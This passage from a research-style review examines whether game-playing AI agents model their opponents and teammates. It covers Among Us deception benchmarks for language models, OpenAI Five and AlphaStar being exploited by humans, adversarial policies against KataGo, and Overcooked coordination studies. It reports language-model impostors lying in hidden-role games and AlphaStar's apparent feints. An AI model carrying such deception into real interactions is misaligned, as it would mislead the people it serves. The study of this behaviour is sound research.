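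A player's role is a hidden fact that also determines the player's goal, so identifying an impostor combines level 1 with a simple form of level 3. Mirakhor scores the identification as 1 minus the average squared error of the stated probabilities. If a crewmate assigns a probability of 70% to the impostor and 10% to each of three innocent players, the average squared error is (0.09 + 3 × 0.01) / 4 = 0.03, and the score is 0.97.

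A crewmate can score high on this scale without knowing who the impostors are. If one of the four other players is an impostor, a crewmate that knows only the number of impostors and gives every other player the same probability would score 0.81. The last column of the table gives this score for each version of the game, next to Mirakhor's results for models playing against copies of themselves.

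| Players | Crew's win rate | Average detection score | Score with equal suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 crewmates, 1 impostor | 94% | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 5 crewmates, 1 impostor | 92% | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 crewmates, 2 impostors | 46% | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 5 crewmates, 2 impostors | 65% | 0.78 | 0.78 |

On average, the models did only somewhat better than suspecting every player equally when there was one impostor, and no better when there were two, although Mirakhor describes detection as solved. The models could still vote correctly, since that only requires suspecting the impostor most. Mirakhor also reports that the stated beliefs were well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities matched how often they were right. A model can be well calibrated and still know very little, because suspecting every player equally is also perfectly calibrated.

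To measure deception, Mirakhor takes the average fall in the crewmates' suspicion of an impostor over a meeting:

ΔS = average of (suspicion before − suspicion after).

If three crewmates' suspicion of the impostor goes from 30%, 40% and 20% before a meeting to 50%, 40% and 30% after it, ΔS is −0.1, meaning that suspicion rose by an average of 10 percentage points. When models played copies of themselves, the average ΔS was negative for all 21 models, ranging from −0.167 to −0.005.

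Ratings based on wins did not reveal this. In games between different models, a model's rating as a crewmate correlated strongly with its detection score (r = 0.81), but its rating as an impostor correlated only weakly with ΔS (r = 0.22). The impostor rating correlated more strongly with a measure that combines kills and survival (r = 0.47). An impostor can win by killing efficiently and surviving, without changing any other player's mind.

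*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 1,100 games of Among Us. The agents deceived mostly by being evasive and seldom told outright lies, and their deception rarely improved their win rate. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a set of four games for language models, has a related problem. In Secret Mafia, another hidden-role game, rankings can depend as much on surviving other players' errors as on strategic skill.

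However, a negative ΔS does not prove that the impostors' lies failed. Crewmates share evidence in meetings, so suspicion of a guilty player would often rise whatever that player said, and a good lie might have kept it from rising further. Mirakhor could test this by comparing these meetings with ones in which the impostor says nothing. The benchmark also intervenes on both sides by offering impostors a choice of three prepared lies and adding a warning to listeners' prompts when a claim contradicts the game's records. It does not measure level 4 directly, because it does not ask impostors what they think the crewmates believe.

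### Whether stated beliefs drive play

A language model does not necessarily base its next move on what it writes about another player. Riemer and colleagues found that Llama 2 predicted its opponents' throws well but replied badly, which is a clear case of literal theory of mind without functional theory of mind.

Lin and Hou looked for such a connection in their poker games. After an agent first wrote a label for an opponent, its play against that opponent changed by 0.51 on their measure, compared with 0.27 at arbitrary points for agents without notes. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). Agents with notes followed a standard chart of which hands to play in 67% of decisions, compared with 79% for agents with advice but no notes. Lin and Hou interpret the departures from the chart as attempts to exploit particular opponents. But if barely more than half of the labels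 were right, many of these adjustments would have been in the wrong direction.

Winnings cannot show whether the notes helped, because players win only what others at the table lose, and either all three players had notes or none did. To find out, Lin and Hou would need to seat agents with and without notes at the same table. They could also swap an agent's notes on two opponents between hands. If the agent then swapped how it treated them, the notes would be guiding its play. This is the same kind of test as replacing the opponent in the matching-pennies network's memory, but much easier because the notes are in plain English.

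The connection is harder to establish for beliefs that an agent states only when asked, as in Among Us. Mirakhor had agents write down their probabilities. For the 11 models that allow it, he also measured the probability that the model would answer "yes" when asked whether a player was the impostor. An impostor keeping up a cover story might write down a probability that differs from its "yes" probability. Agreement between the two would make the answers more credible as reports, but the model could still vote for other reasons.

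*RevengeBench* (2026) controls what an agent knows about its opponent. The agent writes a program to beat another program and revises it over several rounds after seeing the results. It has either no information about the opponent, a reconstruction of the opponent's code based on its behaviour, or the real code. If agents win no more often with the real code than with no information, they have trouble using a model of the opponent. If the real code helps but the reconstruction does not, the difficulty is in obtaining an accurate model.

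## Whether play changes with the opponent, and how the agents were beaten

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar both played against many people in 2019, and some of those people won. If an agent has a usable model of its opponent, its play should change when the opponent keeps doing something unusual.

### Reacting and adapting

According to Berner and colleagues, OpenAI Five relied on large group battles when it was ahead, and avoided fights when it was behind so it could gather resources. This is a reaction to the state of the game, so the agent could play equally cautiously against two very different opponents if both had put it equally far behind.

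An agent adapts within a game if it also uses what this opponent did earlier. Let o be what the agent observes now, and let h and h′ be two histories that lead to the same position. In h the opponent raided the agent's base three times, and in h′ it never did. An agent that adapts has

π(a | h, o) ≠ π(a | h′, o) for some action a.

The two histories also have to give the same information about where the enemy's units are now. Otherwise the agent may only be keeping track of a hidden army, which is level 1.

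Adapting across games means playing differently today because of what the same opponent did yesterday.

| Response | Example | Whether a frozen network can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Reacting | Retreating when five enemies appear | Yes |
| Adapting within a game | Keeping a defender at home after two surprise raids | Yes, if its hidden state retains the raids and training has taught it how to respond |
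| Adapting across games | Choosing a new opening after losing to the same player | No |

A frozen network's weights no longer change. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI switched off learning during the public trial, so every team played the same version. AlphaStar's policy receives observations only from the current game. If an agent's weights are frozen and it receives no observations from earlier games, the same observations produce the same action probabilities in its eleventh game against a team as in its first. A method that beats it 60% of the time will therefore keep winning at that rate.

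Developers can adapt a system between games by retraining it, as OpenAI did with an earlier bot that played Dota 2 one-on-one. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that Pajkatt, a professional, won a game against the bot by buying a magic wand early. He baited the bot into a fight and restored his health with the wand and other items. The bot was usually very good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had never faced anyone with an early wand. OpenAI added that set of items to the bot's training, and within the week the updated bot was beating some of the best players in the world.

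### OpenAI Five's public trial

OpenAI already knew that people could exploit its one-on-one bot. At an event in 2017, players tried to beat it by any means they liked over more than 1,000 games, and OpenAI sorted the successful methods into three types. In the first, players lured the bot's creeps into chasing them around the map until dozens were following and the bot's tower eventually fell. In the second, they used items that made them faster than the bot at the start, which allowed an early kill. In the third, they landed several damaging spells in quick succession before either hero had gained a level, which took a lot of skill.

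Before the trial of OpenAI Five, OpenAI asked how far people could exploit the system or reliably beat it in some other way. From 18 to 21 April 2019, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against it. OpenAI Five lost 42 games, to 29 teams. Excluding its 3,140 wins from abandoned games, it lost 42 of 4,117, or about 1%.

The first human win came after 459 games. ONE Esports identifies the winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, but also mentions allegations of cheating. According to WIN.gg, only three teams had won by the time OpenAI Five had played 1,000 games. Another 26 won in the remaining 6,257 games, or about four new winners per 1,000 games. Players shared the bot's weaknesses on Reddit and Discord throughout, but this seems to have made little difference to most teams.

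One team won ten games in a row, almost a quarter of all the human wins. It must have had a reliable method, because a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only about once in 1,024 attempts. Even a team that won 93% of its games would have only about a 50% chance of such a streak. The other 28 winning teams shared 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won only once.

According to ONE Esports, the players spread out over the lanes to attack buildings and avoided group fights. They killed OpenAI Five's creeps before the creeps reached the players' base, because Dota 2 makes buildings much harder to damage when no attacking creeps are nearby. They used invisibility to escape ambushes and to strike buildings before running away. They also bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once the ancient was exposed, they destroyed it quickly because OpenAI Five did not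 react enough to defend it.

This result counts against the idea that OpenAI Five adapts within a game. The opposing team repeatedly refused to fight and went for buildings, so its plan became easier to recognise as the match went on. Most human teams would probably have kept a player back to defend. OpenAI Five had trained against copies of itself that also relied on large group battles, so it would have met few opponents who played this way.

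However, the agent could have recognised the plan without having learned a good reply. It also could not have responded by buying different items, because a script chose its purchases. ONE Esports quotes Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who called the scripted parts a weakness that more training would not change, but thought the agent could learn to deal with invisibility. The evidence about how the ten-game streak came about is also thin, because it comes from a short news report and not from an analysis of the replays.

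Exploiting OpenAI Five took skill. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that 115 players won at least once, with an average rating of 6,500. By OpenAI's figures from 2017, 58% of players were rated below 3,000 and 99.99% below 7,500. Brockman told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works on bots with hand-written rules. This seems right for ordinary players, though a strong team could evidently win repeatedly.

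Knowing about a weakness did not always help. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG chose heroes for the first game of its match to exploit OpenAI Five's perceived difficulties with early ambushes and randomness, but still lost.

### AlphaStar's loss to MaNa

In December 2018, early versions of AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, each by five games to nil. These versions could see everything outside the fog of war at once, without moving a camera. On 24 January 2019, MaNa played a live game against a new version that had to use a camera, and won.

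The Escapist gives the clearest account. AlphaStar was advancing on MaNa's base with a large army when MaNa flew a couple of units into the middle of AlphaStar's base, where they could do some damage but posed no serious threat. AlphaStar turned its whole army around to deal with them. Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019) differs about which units MaNa used, but also describes him luring AlphaStar back, and adds that AlphaStar made the same mistake repeatedly. This slowed its economic growth, and MaNa eventually destroyed it.

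The first time AlphaStar turned back, it was reacting to a threat. An agent that adapted within the game would have left a few units at home after the second or third raid and attacked with the rest. MaNa, by contrast, seems to have noticed during the game that AlphaStar preferred to move its army as one block, and built his plan around this. He had never played this agent before. Each of the ten games in December was also against a different agent, so nobody had been able to study one over several games.

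Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, considers three explanations for the loss to MaNa: the camera was too difficult for the agent, it had trained for too short a time, or AlphaStar had always had obvious weaknesses and MaNa had found one. He thinks the first two mattered most. The new agent seemed less able to handle events on opposite sides of the map, possibly because it could no longer look at both at once. It had also trained for only seven days, about as long as the agents that played TLO, which had lost 94% of their training games against the agents that later beat MaNa.

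There are reasons to doubt that comparison. DeepMind trained the camera version against an existing league, so a week of training probably helped it more than it helped the earlier agents. On DeepMind's internal scale, the camera version was rated above 7,000, close to a version trained without the camera restriction, while the agents that beat TLO were rated at about 5,500.

The third explanation fits these ratings better because the ratings depend on the opponents in the league. If few of those opponents flew small groups of units into an enemy base, an agent could reach a rating of 7,000 without learning how to respond. Korzekwa accepts that this explanation is hard to rule out. In that case, the December agents might also have lost to this tactic had MaNa tried it in time.

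MaNa had also misjudged AlphaStar, because his expectations about opponents came from playing people. After losing all five games in December, he said he had realised how much his play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions.

### Anonymous games on Battle.net

The final AlphaStar agents played 30 games for each race on Battle.net, against opponents chosen by the matchmaking system. They started from the ratings of earlier versions that had played 60 games. Vinyals and colleagues kept the games anonymous so that the opposition would stay roughly the same while they measured AlphaStar's strength. Opponents who knew they were facing AlphaStar and could ask for a rematch would have improved against it from game to game, making its rating harder to interpret.

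These conditions therefore prevented the kind of repeated attempts that produced the ten-game streak against OpenAI Five. An agent rated in the top 0.2% could still have a weakness that any good player could exploit after ten games against it. In DeepMind's announcement of the results, MaNa said that, as a professional, he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

AlphaStar played anonymously, but some players worked out afterwards that they had faced it, mainly because it never used control groups, the shortcuts that people use to select a set of units. In some of the replays these players shared, Korzekwa saw the agent trap itself behind its own buildings, crowd its army into a dangerous bottleneck, or fail to change tactics that were not working.

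We would expect the last of these from an agent that does not adapt within a game. But Korzekwa wrote before DeepMind published its results, and the replays may have come from versions weaker than the final one. He also did not count how often the agent changed its tactics, and people are more likely to share a replay in which their opponent did something strange.

DeepMind released the replays of its Battle.net games, so researchers can check this more systematically. They could compare games in which AlphaStar's scout saw an aircraft building with games in which the opponent had one but the scout missed it. If AlphaStar built anti-air defences sooner in the first group, it was responding to what it scouted. With 30 games per race, though, there would be few to compare. If a fifth of opponents opened with air units, as in the earlier example, each agent would have met about six.

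Even a clear difference would show only that AlphaStar reacts to what its scouts find. To show that it adapts to a player's style, researchers would need situations in which it had the same information about the enemy's units and buildings but had seen the opponent behave differently earlier. The closest evidence so far comes from the smaller replica that Huang and colleagues trained. Which technology building it built first depended less on the opponent than it did in the version with a dedicated opponent model.

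### Whether AlphaStar learned to feint

In a survey of deception by AI systems, Park and colleagues (2024) write that AlphaStar learned to feint, which means threatening an attack in one place to draw defenders away from another. If AlphaStar did this because it understood what its opponent would believe, it would be using level 4 modelling.

Neither the main text of the paper by Vinyals and colleagues nor DeepMind's two announcements mention feints. A replay can show that an army moved north, the defenders followed, and an attack came in the south, but not why the army moved north. AlphaStar may have planned the whole sequence, or it may have intended to attack in the north and changed course when the defenders arrived. To tell these apart, an observer would have to check, across many such movements, whether the southern force set out before the defenders moved.

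Even if AlphaStar feints deliberately, reinforcement learning can teach this without any representation of beliefs. An example with invented numbers shows how. An attacker displays part of its army in the north, then either attacks there or strikes in the south. The table gives the attacker's chance of success.

| Attacker's choice | Defenders move north | Defenders stay where they are |
|---|---|---|
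| Feint in the north, attack in the south | 80% | 30% |
| Attack in the north | 40% | 60% |

If q is the probability that the defenders move north, the feint succeeds with probability 0.8q + 0.3(1 − q) and the direct attack with probability 0.4q + 0.6(1 − q). The feint is better when q is above 3/7 (about 43%). Against opponents who move north 70% of the time, the feint succeeds in 65% of games and the direct attack in 46%, so training makes feints more probable. The agent can learn this from a history of successful feints alone, without estimating q or knowing that the defenders moved because they expected an attack.

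OpenAI's one-on-one bot learned something very similar. In August 2017, a new version began to lose a lot of health at the start of its test games, and OpenAI considered going back to an older one. It then noticed that the bot's later play was excellent and that the early losses were bait, which drew other bots into attacking. OpenAI used the older version for the opening of each game until the bots learned, through further self-play, to counter this strategy. In Upcomer's *Elon Musk's OpenAI bot beats top Dota 2 players*, Brockman says that the bot learned both to bait and to exploit others who bait.

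We would expect this from the numbers above. The bait worked until the copies stopped falling for it. OpenAI at first thought the behaviour was a fault, because the bot loses health for nothing unless its opponent takes the bait.

An agent should use a belief-based feint at different times from a habitual one. In the example, if the opponent doesn't see the feint, the defenders stay where they are, and the feint succeeds only 30% of the time, compared with 60% for the direct attack. A player who keeps track of what the opponent can see will therefore attack directly. But training can also teach an agent to feint only when an enemy unit is close to the decoy, which is a rule about the unit's position rather than about a belief. Researchers would therefore have to test the agent where the usual cue is misleading, such as when an enemy unit is close to the decoy but can't see it because the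 decoy is on higher ground. If the agent attacked directly there, despite having rarely feinted near high ground in training, a simple rule about distance could not explain its choice.

In the game that MaNa won, his observer, a scouting unit that is normally invisible, followed AlphaStar's army. According to Synced, the commentator Artosis said that AlphaStar either didn't know about the observer or didn't care. The incident is evidence of whether AlphaStar considers what its opponent can see only if AlphaStar had detected the observer, in which case it apparently gave little weight to MaNa being able to watch its army move.

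### Opponents trained to find a weakness

MaNa and the players in the public trial had to find weaknesses themselves. Researchers can also train an agent solely to beat one particular finished agent. DeepMind's main exploiters did essentially the same thing during training, except that their targets could still learn from losing.

Gleave and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Policies* (2020) with simulated two- and four-legged robots that had learned contests such as wrestling through self-play. In one contest, a humanoid robot tries to run past another that has to block it. The adversary learned to fall to the ground and lie in an odd position without trying to block, and the runner often fell over too. The adversary won by putting the runner in a situation unlike those it had trained on.

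Gleave and colleagues then hid the adversary's position from the runner, which did much better against the adversary as a result but worse against normal opponents. These changes show that the runner's network used its observations of the opponent. It had learned to respond to opponents that moved in familiar ways, and the same responses were harmful when an opponent did something else. A successful probe for the opponent's position, or even its next movement, would not have revealed this weakness.

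Some of the same researchers later attacked KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary that won almost all of its games against KataGo, even though human amateurs can beat the adversary. In its best-known method, the adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not respond to the danger until it is too late to save the ring. People have learned the method and used it, without a computer's help, to beat strong Go programs.

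Go has no fog of war, and KataGo, unlike OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, searches through possible future moves before it plays. Despite full information and search, it misjudged a position on the board. Even a player that knew exactly what the adversary intended would have lost if it wrongly believed that the ring was safe.

Defending against such attacks has proved difficult. Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*: training on positions from the known attack, repeatedly training against new adversaries, and using a different kind of network. Some protected against known attacks, but none held up against an adversary trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were again variations on the ring.

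This weakens the robust-policy view, at least as a claim about every possible opponent. It also makes the declining success of exploiters in the AlphaStar league less reassuring, because a new adversary trained for longer against the finished agent might still have found a weakness. Similarly, OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate measures how the agent did against the strategies people tried over four days, not against the strategy most likely to beat it.

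### Being tricked and being unable to learn from it

Even people who are very good at reading others fall for tricks. Professional StarCraft players feint because other professionals respond to feints. In the example above, suppose 80% of the armies that appear in the north really attack there. The defenders then do best to move north when they see one, because the attacker succeeds 48% of the time if they move and 54% if they stay. They will be tricked in the other 20% of cases, even though they have estimated the odds correctly. A player who ignored where an attack seemed to be coming from could not be tricked this way. One successful trick is therefore weak evidence that the victim has no model of the opponent, and may even suggest that the victim had an expectation that could be exploited.

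A frozen network starts every game with no memory of the last one, so its repeated defeats do not show how well it models opponents during a game. People usually stop falling for the same trick, and a human team would have defended its ancient after several games against the team that won ten in a row. But a person who forgot each match as soon as it ended could lose to the same plan ten times and still have an excellent theory of mind.

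It is fairer to judge the agents on tricks repeated within a single game, where their hidden state could retain information from earlier attempts. AlphaStar's loss to MaNa is the most relevant defeat, because by Synced's account the agent made the same mistake several times within minutes. But it is only one game, played by a prototype that had trained for a week. Researchers with access to the final agent could make the same small raid five times in each of several hundred games and compare its fifth response with its first. They would also need games without the first four raids, in which the fifth came at the same point, with the two armies equally strong. If AlphaStar defended the same way in both sets of games, it had learned nothing from the earlier raids that affected its play.

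## Whether the skill carries over to unfamiliar teammates

An agent often benefits when an opponent plays strangely, even if it doesn't understand why, but strange play by a teammate may hurt its own side. OpenAI Five practised against older versions of itself, but its four teammates were copies of the current network in every training game. AlphaStar played one-on-one, so it offers no evidence about teammates.

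### Five copies of one network

The five replicas that control OpenAI Five's heroes have identical weights and receive nearly the same observations. According to Berner and colleagues, the main differences are that each replica also receives a description of its hero, a small map of the hero's surroundings, its own previous action, and a few relations such as the hero's distance from every other unit. Each replica has its own hidden state, and none has direct access to another's.

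A pooling step shares some of the inputs that differ between the five heroes. Before the LSTM, each replica condenses its observations into a long vector. For every position in the first quarter of that vector, the system takes the largest of the five replicas' values and passes it to all of them. If one position has a high value when a hero is attacking a certain tower, and the five values are 0.1, 0, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2, every replica receives 0.8, which indicates that someone is attacking the tower but not who. OpenAI did not test whether the inputs that differ between heroes matter, and Berner and colleagues think the agent might not need them at all.

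A hero needs to learn very little about a teammate that is its own copy. If i is the hero that a replica controls, its policy is

π(a | o₁, …, oₜ, i),

and a teammate's policy is the same function with that teammate's hero j in place of i, apart from the small differences in their inputs. A network that has learned how to play each hero has therefore also learned what its teammates tend to do. It could in principle use this knowledge to predict them.

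Copies also usually have the same information. If a ward reveals an enemy hero in the trees, all five copies receive the sighting at once. Training therefore gives them almost no practice with a teammate who has missed something or believes something false, the kind of teammate level 4 modelling would help with. Human teammates see one part of the map at a time and can easily miss the enemy. A copy that expects a person to retreat, as another copy would, may leave that person to fight alone.

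Copies can also coordinate through arbitrary rules. In the earlier example of two heroes who must attack the same tower, separate coin tosses halved their chance of success. Two copies could avoid this by attacking the top tower whenever their team's gold, which the enemy cannot see, is an even number. Nobody has shown that OpenAI Five uses such a rule, but self-play would reward one that worked. A human teammate would have no way of knowing the rule.

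OpenAI left one part of the teamwork to a script. The script used the network's prediction of each hero's final wealth rank to decide who should buy items for the whole team, such as wards. In human teams, the players who expect to end up poorest usually buy these items.

### Sharing the reward

Rewards for winning or for destroying a tower go to the whole team, but many others, such as those for collecting gold, go to a single hero. The team spirit setting, τ, controls how much of its teammates' rewards each hero shares. If hero i earns ρ_i itself, its final reward is

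r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τ · (mean ρ),

where the mean is over all five heroes. For example, if one hero earns 10 and the others earn nothing, the mean is 2. With τ = 0.3, the hero that earned the reward receives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and each of the others receives 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The total is still 10. With τ = 1, all five receive 2.

Sharing rewards in this way can teach a hero to help its teammates without any model of what they want, because their gains are already part of its own reward. Suppose a hero can take something worth 4 to itself or leave it for a stronger teammate who would gain 6. The hero receives 4(1 − τ) + 0.8τ if it takes the reward and 1.2τ if it leaves it. Leaving it is better once τ exceeds about 0.91, so training would then make the hero more likely to leave it. Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five learned to concentrate resources in its strongest heroes, as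 human teams do.

However, this depends on the teammate using what it is given. At τ = 1, the hero receives 0.8 for taking the reward and an average of 1.2p for leaving it, where p is the probability that the teammate collects it. Leaving it is therefore better only if p is above two thirds. If copies of the agent collect it 95% of the time and a human teammate does so half the time, leaving the reward helps in self-play but lowers the hero's expected reward when it plays with the human.

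OpenAI also tested how team spirit (τ) affects learning. In small-scale training runs, agents with τ = 0 improved fastest up to a rating of about 125, while τ = 0.5 gave the greatest speed-up at ratings of 150 and 175. Berner and colleagues explain that a low setting makes it clearer early on which hero's actions earned the reward. They expected τ = 1 to be best later because it matches the team's real objective, and they raised OpenAI Five's setting from 0.3 to 1 during training. The experiment did not test this expectation, because it stopped far below 254, the agent's rating when it beat OG.

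In another small experiment, OpenAI rewarded agents only for winning or losing, with no separate rewards for the steps that lead to a win. The agents still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, and in recordings they appeared to coordinate their fights late in the game. A common goal and enough practice with copies of themselves can therefore produce some teamwork.

### People and bots on the same team

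At the April 2019 event where OpenAI Five beat OG, OpenAI also showed a cooperative match between mixed teams of humans and bots. WIN.gg reports that well-known figures from the Dota 2 community each played on a team with three bots. Sheever, a commentator, said afterwards that it felt nice and that "my Viper gave his life for me at some point", referring to a bot playing the hero Viper. She joked that the bot had believed in her, which she didn't often get from human teammates.

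The reward is enough to explain such a sacrifice. A hero's death carries a penalty of 1 point, but with team spirit at 1 all five heroes share it equally, at 0.2 each. The bot therefore receives the same penalty whether it or its teammate dies. It may sacrifice itself because the team's position is better if the teammate survives, without estimating how skilled the teammate is.

OpenAI described the match as an example of zero-shot transfer, meaning that the agent played with people without having trained to do so. OpenAI was surprised at how well this worked and relayed favourable reports from its testers. The World Economic Forum's *These five algorithms worked together to beat humans at a video game* (2018) had already reported that the bots kept cooperating when a person replaced one of them. According to WIN.gg, 18,689 people played in the cooperative mode during the public trial that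 followed the match with OG.

Engadget's *AI defeated a top-tier 'Dota 2' esports team* contains the stronger claim that OpenAI Five could learn from its human partners' play styles. This is doubtful because OpenAI had switched off learning for the public trial, and a pleasant match is not evidence that the agent adapted within a game.

The mixed match was a demonstration and did not test coordination. Both teams included bots, so a mixed team was bound to win, and no comparison showed how much better or worse the bots played with people than with copies of themselves. Comparing mixed teams with all-human teams would not be enough either. If two amateurs won 70% of their games with three bots and 20% with three other amateurs, the bots' individual skill could explain the whole difference. DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents were also very strong players, which may have influenced the people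 who rated them as good partners.

A fairer test would team three heroes controlled by OpenAI Five with two controlled by Rerun, the separately trained agent that beat it in over 98% of games. If this team did worse than five copies of OpenAI Five against the same opponents, the cause would probably be poor coordination rather than Rerun's individual skill.

### Self-play agents in a shared kitchen

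*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes a more controlled test in a simplified version of Overcooked. Each soup takes three onions and earns both cooks 20 points. The whole kitchen and the partner's position are visible, so the fog of war cannot explain a failure to coordinate. The five kitchens pose different problems. In Cramped Room, for example, the cooks mainly have to avoid blocking each other, and in Forced Coordination neither can serve a soup alone.

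Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing together. They divided the recordings for each kitchen in two and trained a separate network to imitate the players in each half. One network became a training partner for a new agent, and the other stood in for a human when they tested the agents, in tests lasting 400 time steps each.

| Agent | Training partner | Result with the human stand-in |
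|---|---|---|
| Self-play | A copy of itself | Far below its score with a copy |
| Population | Agents from a population of three | Also far below its score with its usual partners |
| Imitation | None; it copied recorded people | Usually between the self-play and human-aware agents |
| Human-aware | Self-play in most kitchens, then the other imitation network | Much better than self-play, and closer to the best achievable score |

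Part of the self-play agent's drop is unavoidable, because the human stand-in is a weaker cook than the agent's copy. To estimate how well a well-prepared partner could do, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the stand-in. The self-play agent fell well short of that estimate, so the stand-in's weaker cooking does not fully explain its poor results.

They then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The human-aware agent did better than both the self-play and population agents in three kitchens, and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over both was statistically significant (p = 0.01 for self-play and p < 0.01 for the population agent). In some cases it earned more with a person than two people did together.

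The evidence from people is weaker than that from simulation. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what it would do. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). People also learned to work around the agents' habits, which the imitation network could not do. This probably helped the self-play agents most, because their habits were the hardest to adapt to.

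### Why a partner that differs from a copy causes trouble

Carroll and colleagues describe self-play agents that used only the top pot in one kitchen. When a human began to fill the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for the human to serve a soup from the top one. In Coordination Ring, where the cooks move around a central counter, self-play agents usually played as if everyone would go in the same direction for a given part of the task. They collided with people who went the other way until the people gave way.

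An invented example shows why self-play encourages an agent to rely on its partner. In a cooking game, the agent can either do a simple job alone for 5 points or make its part of a soup, which earns 8 points if the partner does the rest and 1 if not. If the partner helps with probability p, the soup earns an average of 8p + (1 − p) points, which is more than 5 only when p is above about 57%. An agent that trains with a copy of itself that always helps will learn to make the soup. It would earn more by working alone when paired with a person who helps half the time, but it had no reason in training to learn when to do so.

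Carroll and colleagues contrast this with a small competitive game in which the agent chooses a move that guarantees it at least 3 points and gets 7 if its opponent errs. This difference is one reason OpenAI Five's success against people does not show how well it would work with them.

Carroll and colleagues also used each network to predict what the people in the experiment would do. The self-play and population networks predicted poorly, but the imitation networks did reasonably well. Carroll and colleagues conclude that self-play agents are "effectively using a bad model of the human". This fairly describes the behaviour that self-play prepares an agent for, but it does not show that the network contains a prediction of its partner's next move, since a fixed habit of using the top pot would cause the same failure.

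Training with the imitation network may have helped because it taught the agent how people behave, or because the network's errors exposed the agent to more kinds of situation. Carroll and colleagues think the second explanation is unlikely to account for the whole benefit, because a planning program that can act in any situation also did badly when it assumed its partner would play perfectly. The planner improved when it had an exact model of its partner, but with a slightly wrong model it could do much worse, because the two cooks got stuck in loops.

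They still accept that sufficiently varied training might recover most of the lost performance without human data. The results from their population agent did not rule this out, because it trained in a population of only three networks with the same architecture. Each agent also learned just one kitchen.

The Overcooked results do not apply directly to OpenAI Five. Dota 2 heroes have more room to work independently than two cooks in a narrow kitchen, and OpenAI Five trained with random combinations of heroes. It also has an LSTM, which lets it carry information from one step to the next, while the self-play and human-aware agents in Overcooked had no such memory. OpenAI Five could therefore in principle learn about an unfamiliar teammate during a game, although training with copies of itself did little to reward this.

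### Testing agents with one another

Researchers can look for the same problem without recruiting people through cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. In an invented example, agents A and B have each learned to walk clockwise around a counter, and agent C has learned to walk anticlockwise. The table gives the score of each pair.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 180 | 40 |
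| B | 180 | 200 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 200 |

The diagonal gives the self-play scores, which are all 200. The cross-play scores average about 87, so the three agents play much worse with one another than with copies of themselves. If researchers had tested only A and B, the cross-play average would have been 180, and they would have missed the problem. An agent can also do well in cross-play but fail with people, if all the agents share habits that people do not have.

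These hidden agreements are especially important in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must rely on a limited number of hints. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use "red" or "yellow" to signal that a player's newest card was safe to play. Copies of these agents understood the signal, but no human would have guessed it.

Mirakhor found the same difference in Hanabi agents trained on recorded games. Their self-play scores stayed high, but their cross-play scores fell sharply. He proposed a remedy called BEACON. It sorts the recordings into groups that seem to follow different conventions, trains a specialist on each group, and then trains an agent to play well with all the specialists. Finally, the agent practises online, using belief models to generate other ways the game could have continued.

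BEACON scored higher in cross-play than the methods Mirakhor compared it with, and it needed fewer than 6 billion frames of training, while some of them needed 20 billion or more. With human partners, however, it did only about as well as a leading alternative that it had beaten in cross-play. When Mirakhor removed the belief-based step, which models hidden information, the agent still improved, but more slowly, so this step was not the only source of its coordination. Relying too heavily on the step made training unstable.

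### Training with more kinds of partner

Ruhdorfer explains that several methods for Overcooked first create a varied population of agents and then train a new agent to work well with all of them. One of these methods, Fictitious Co-Play, includes many ways of earning a high score but still leaves out some reasonable partners.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where a person wants to make only tomato soup, perhaps because they dislike onions. The Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions to the person's tomatoes anyway, which made the soups worthless. The paper argues that the training population should also include partners with different preferences, even if those preferences earn less reward.

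An agent could learn to help such a person without inferring a preference, by adding whatever is already in the pot. That requires no information about who put it there. The agent's choice once the pot is empty again is a better test. If it fetches a tomato because its partner used tomatoes for the last three soups, it has learned something about that partner. This could still be a level 2 prediction rather than a level 3 inference about what the partner likes.

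*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) investigated why varied training helps. It tested four agents with 25 people and reports that in Coordination Ring only CoMeDi, an agent trained on several conventions, scored significantly higher than the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner, though the evidence is modest (p = 0.045). It also examined whether CoMeDi had found one convention that people happen to use or had learned to handle a wider range of situations. Of 5,000 observations from its games with people, 2,349 (47%) clearly belonged to one particular convention. The rest did not, so matching people's convention was probably not enough to explain CoMeDi's success, although some of those observations may have been compatible with several conventions.

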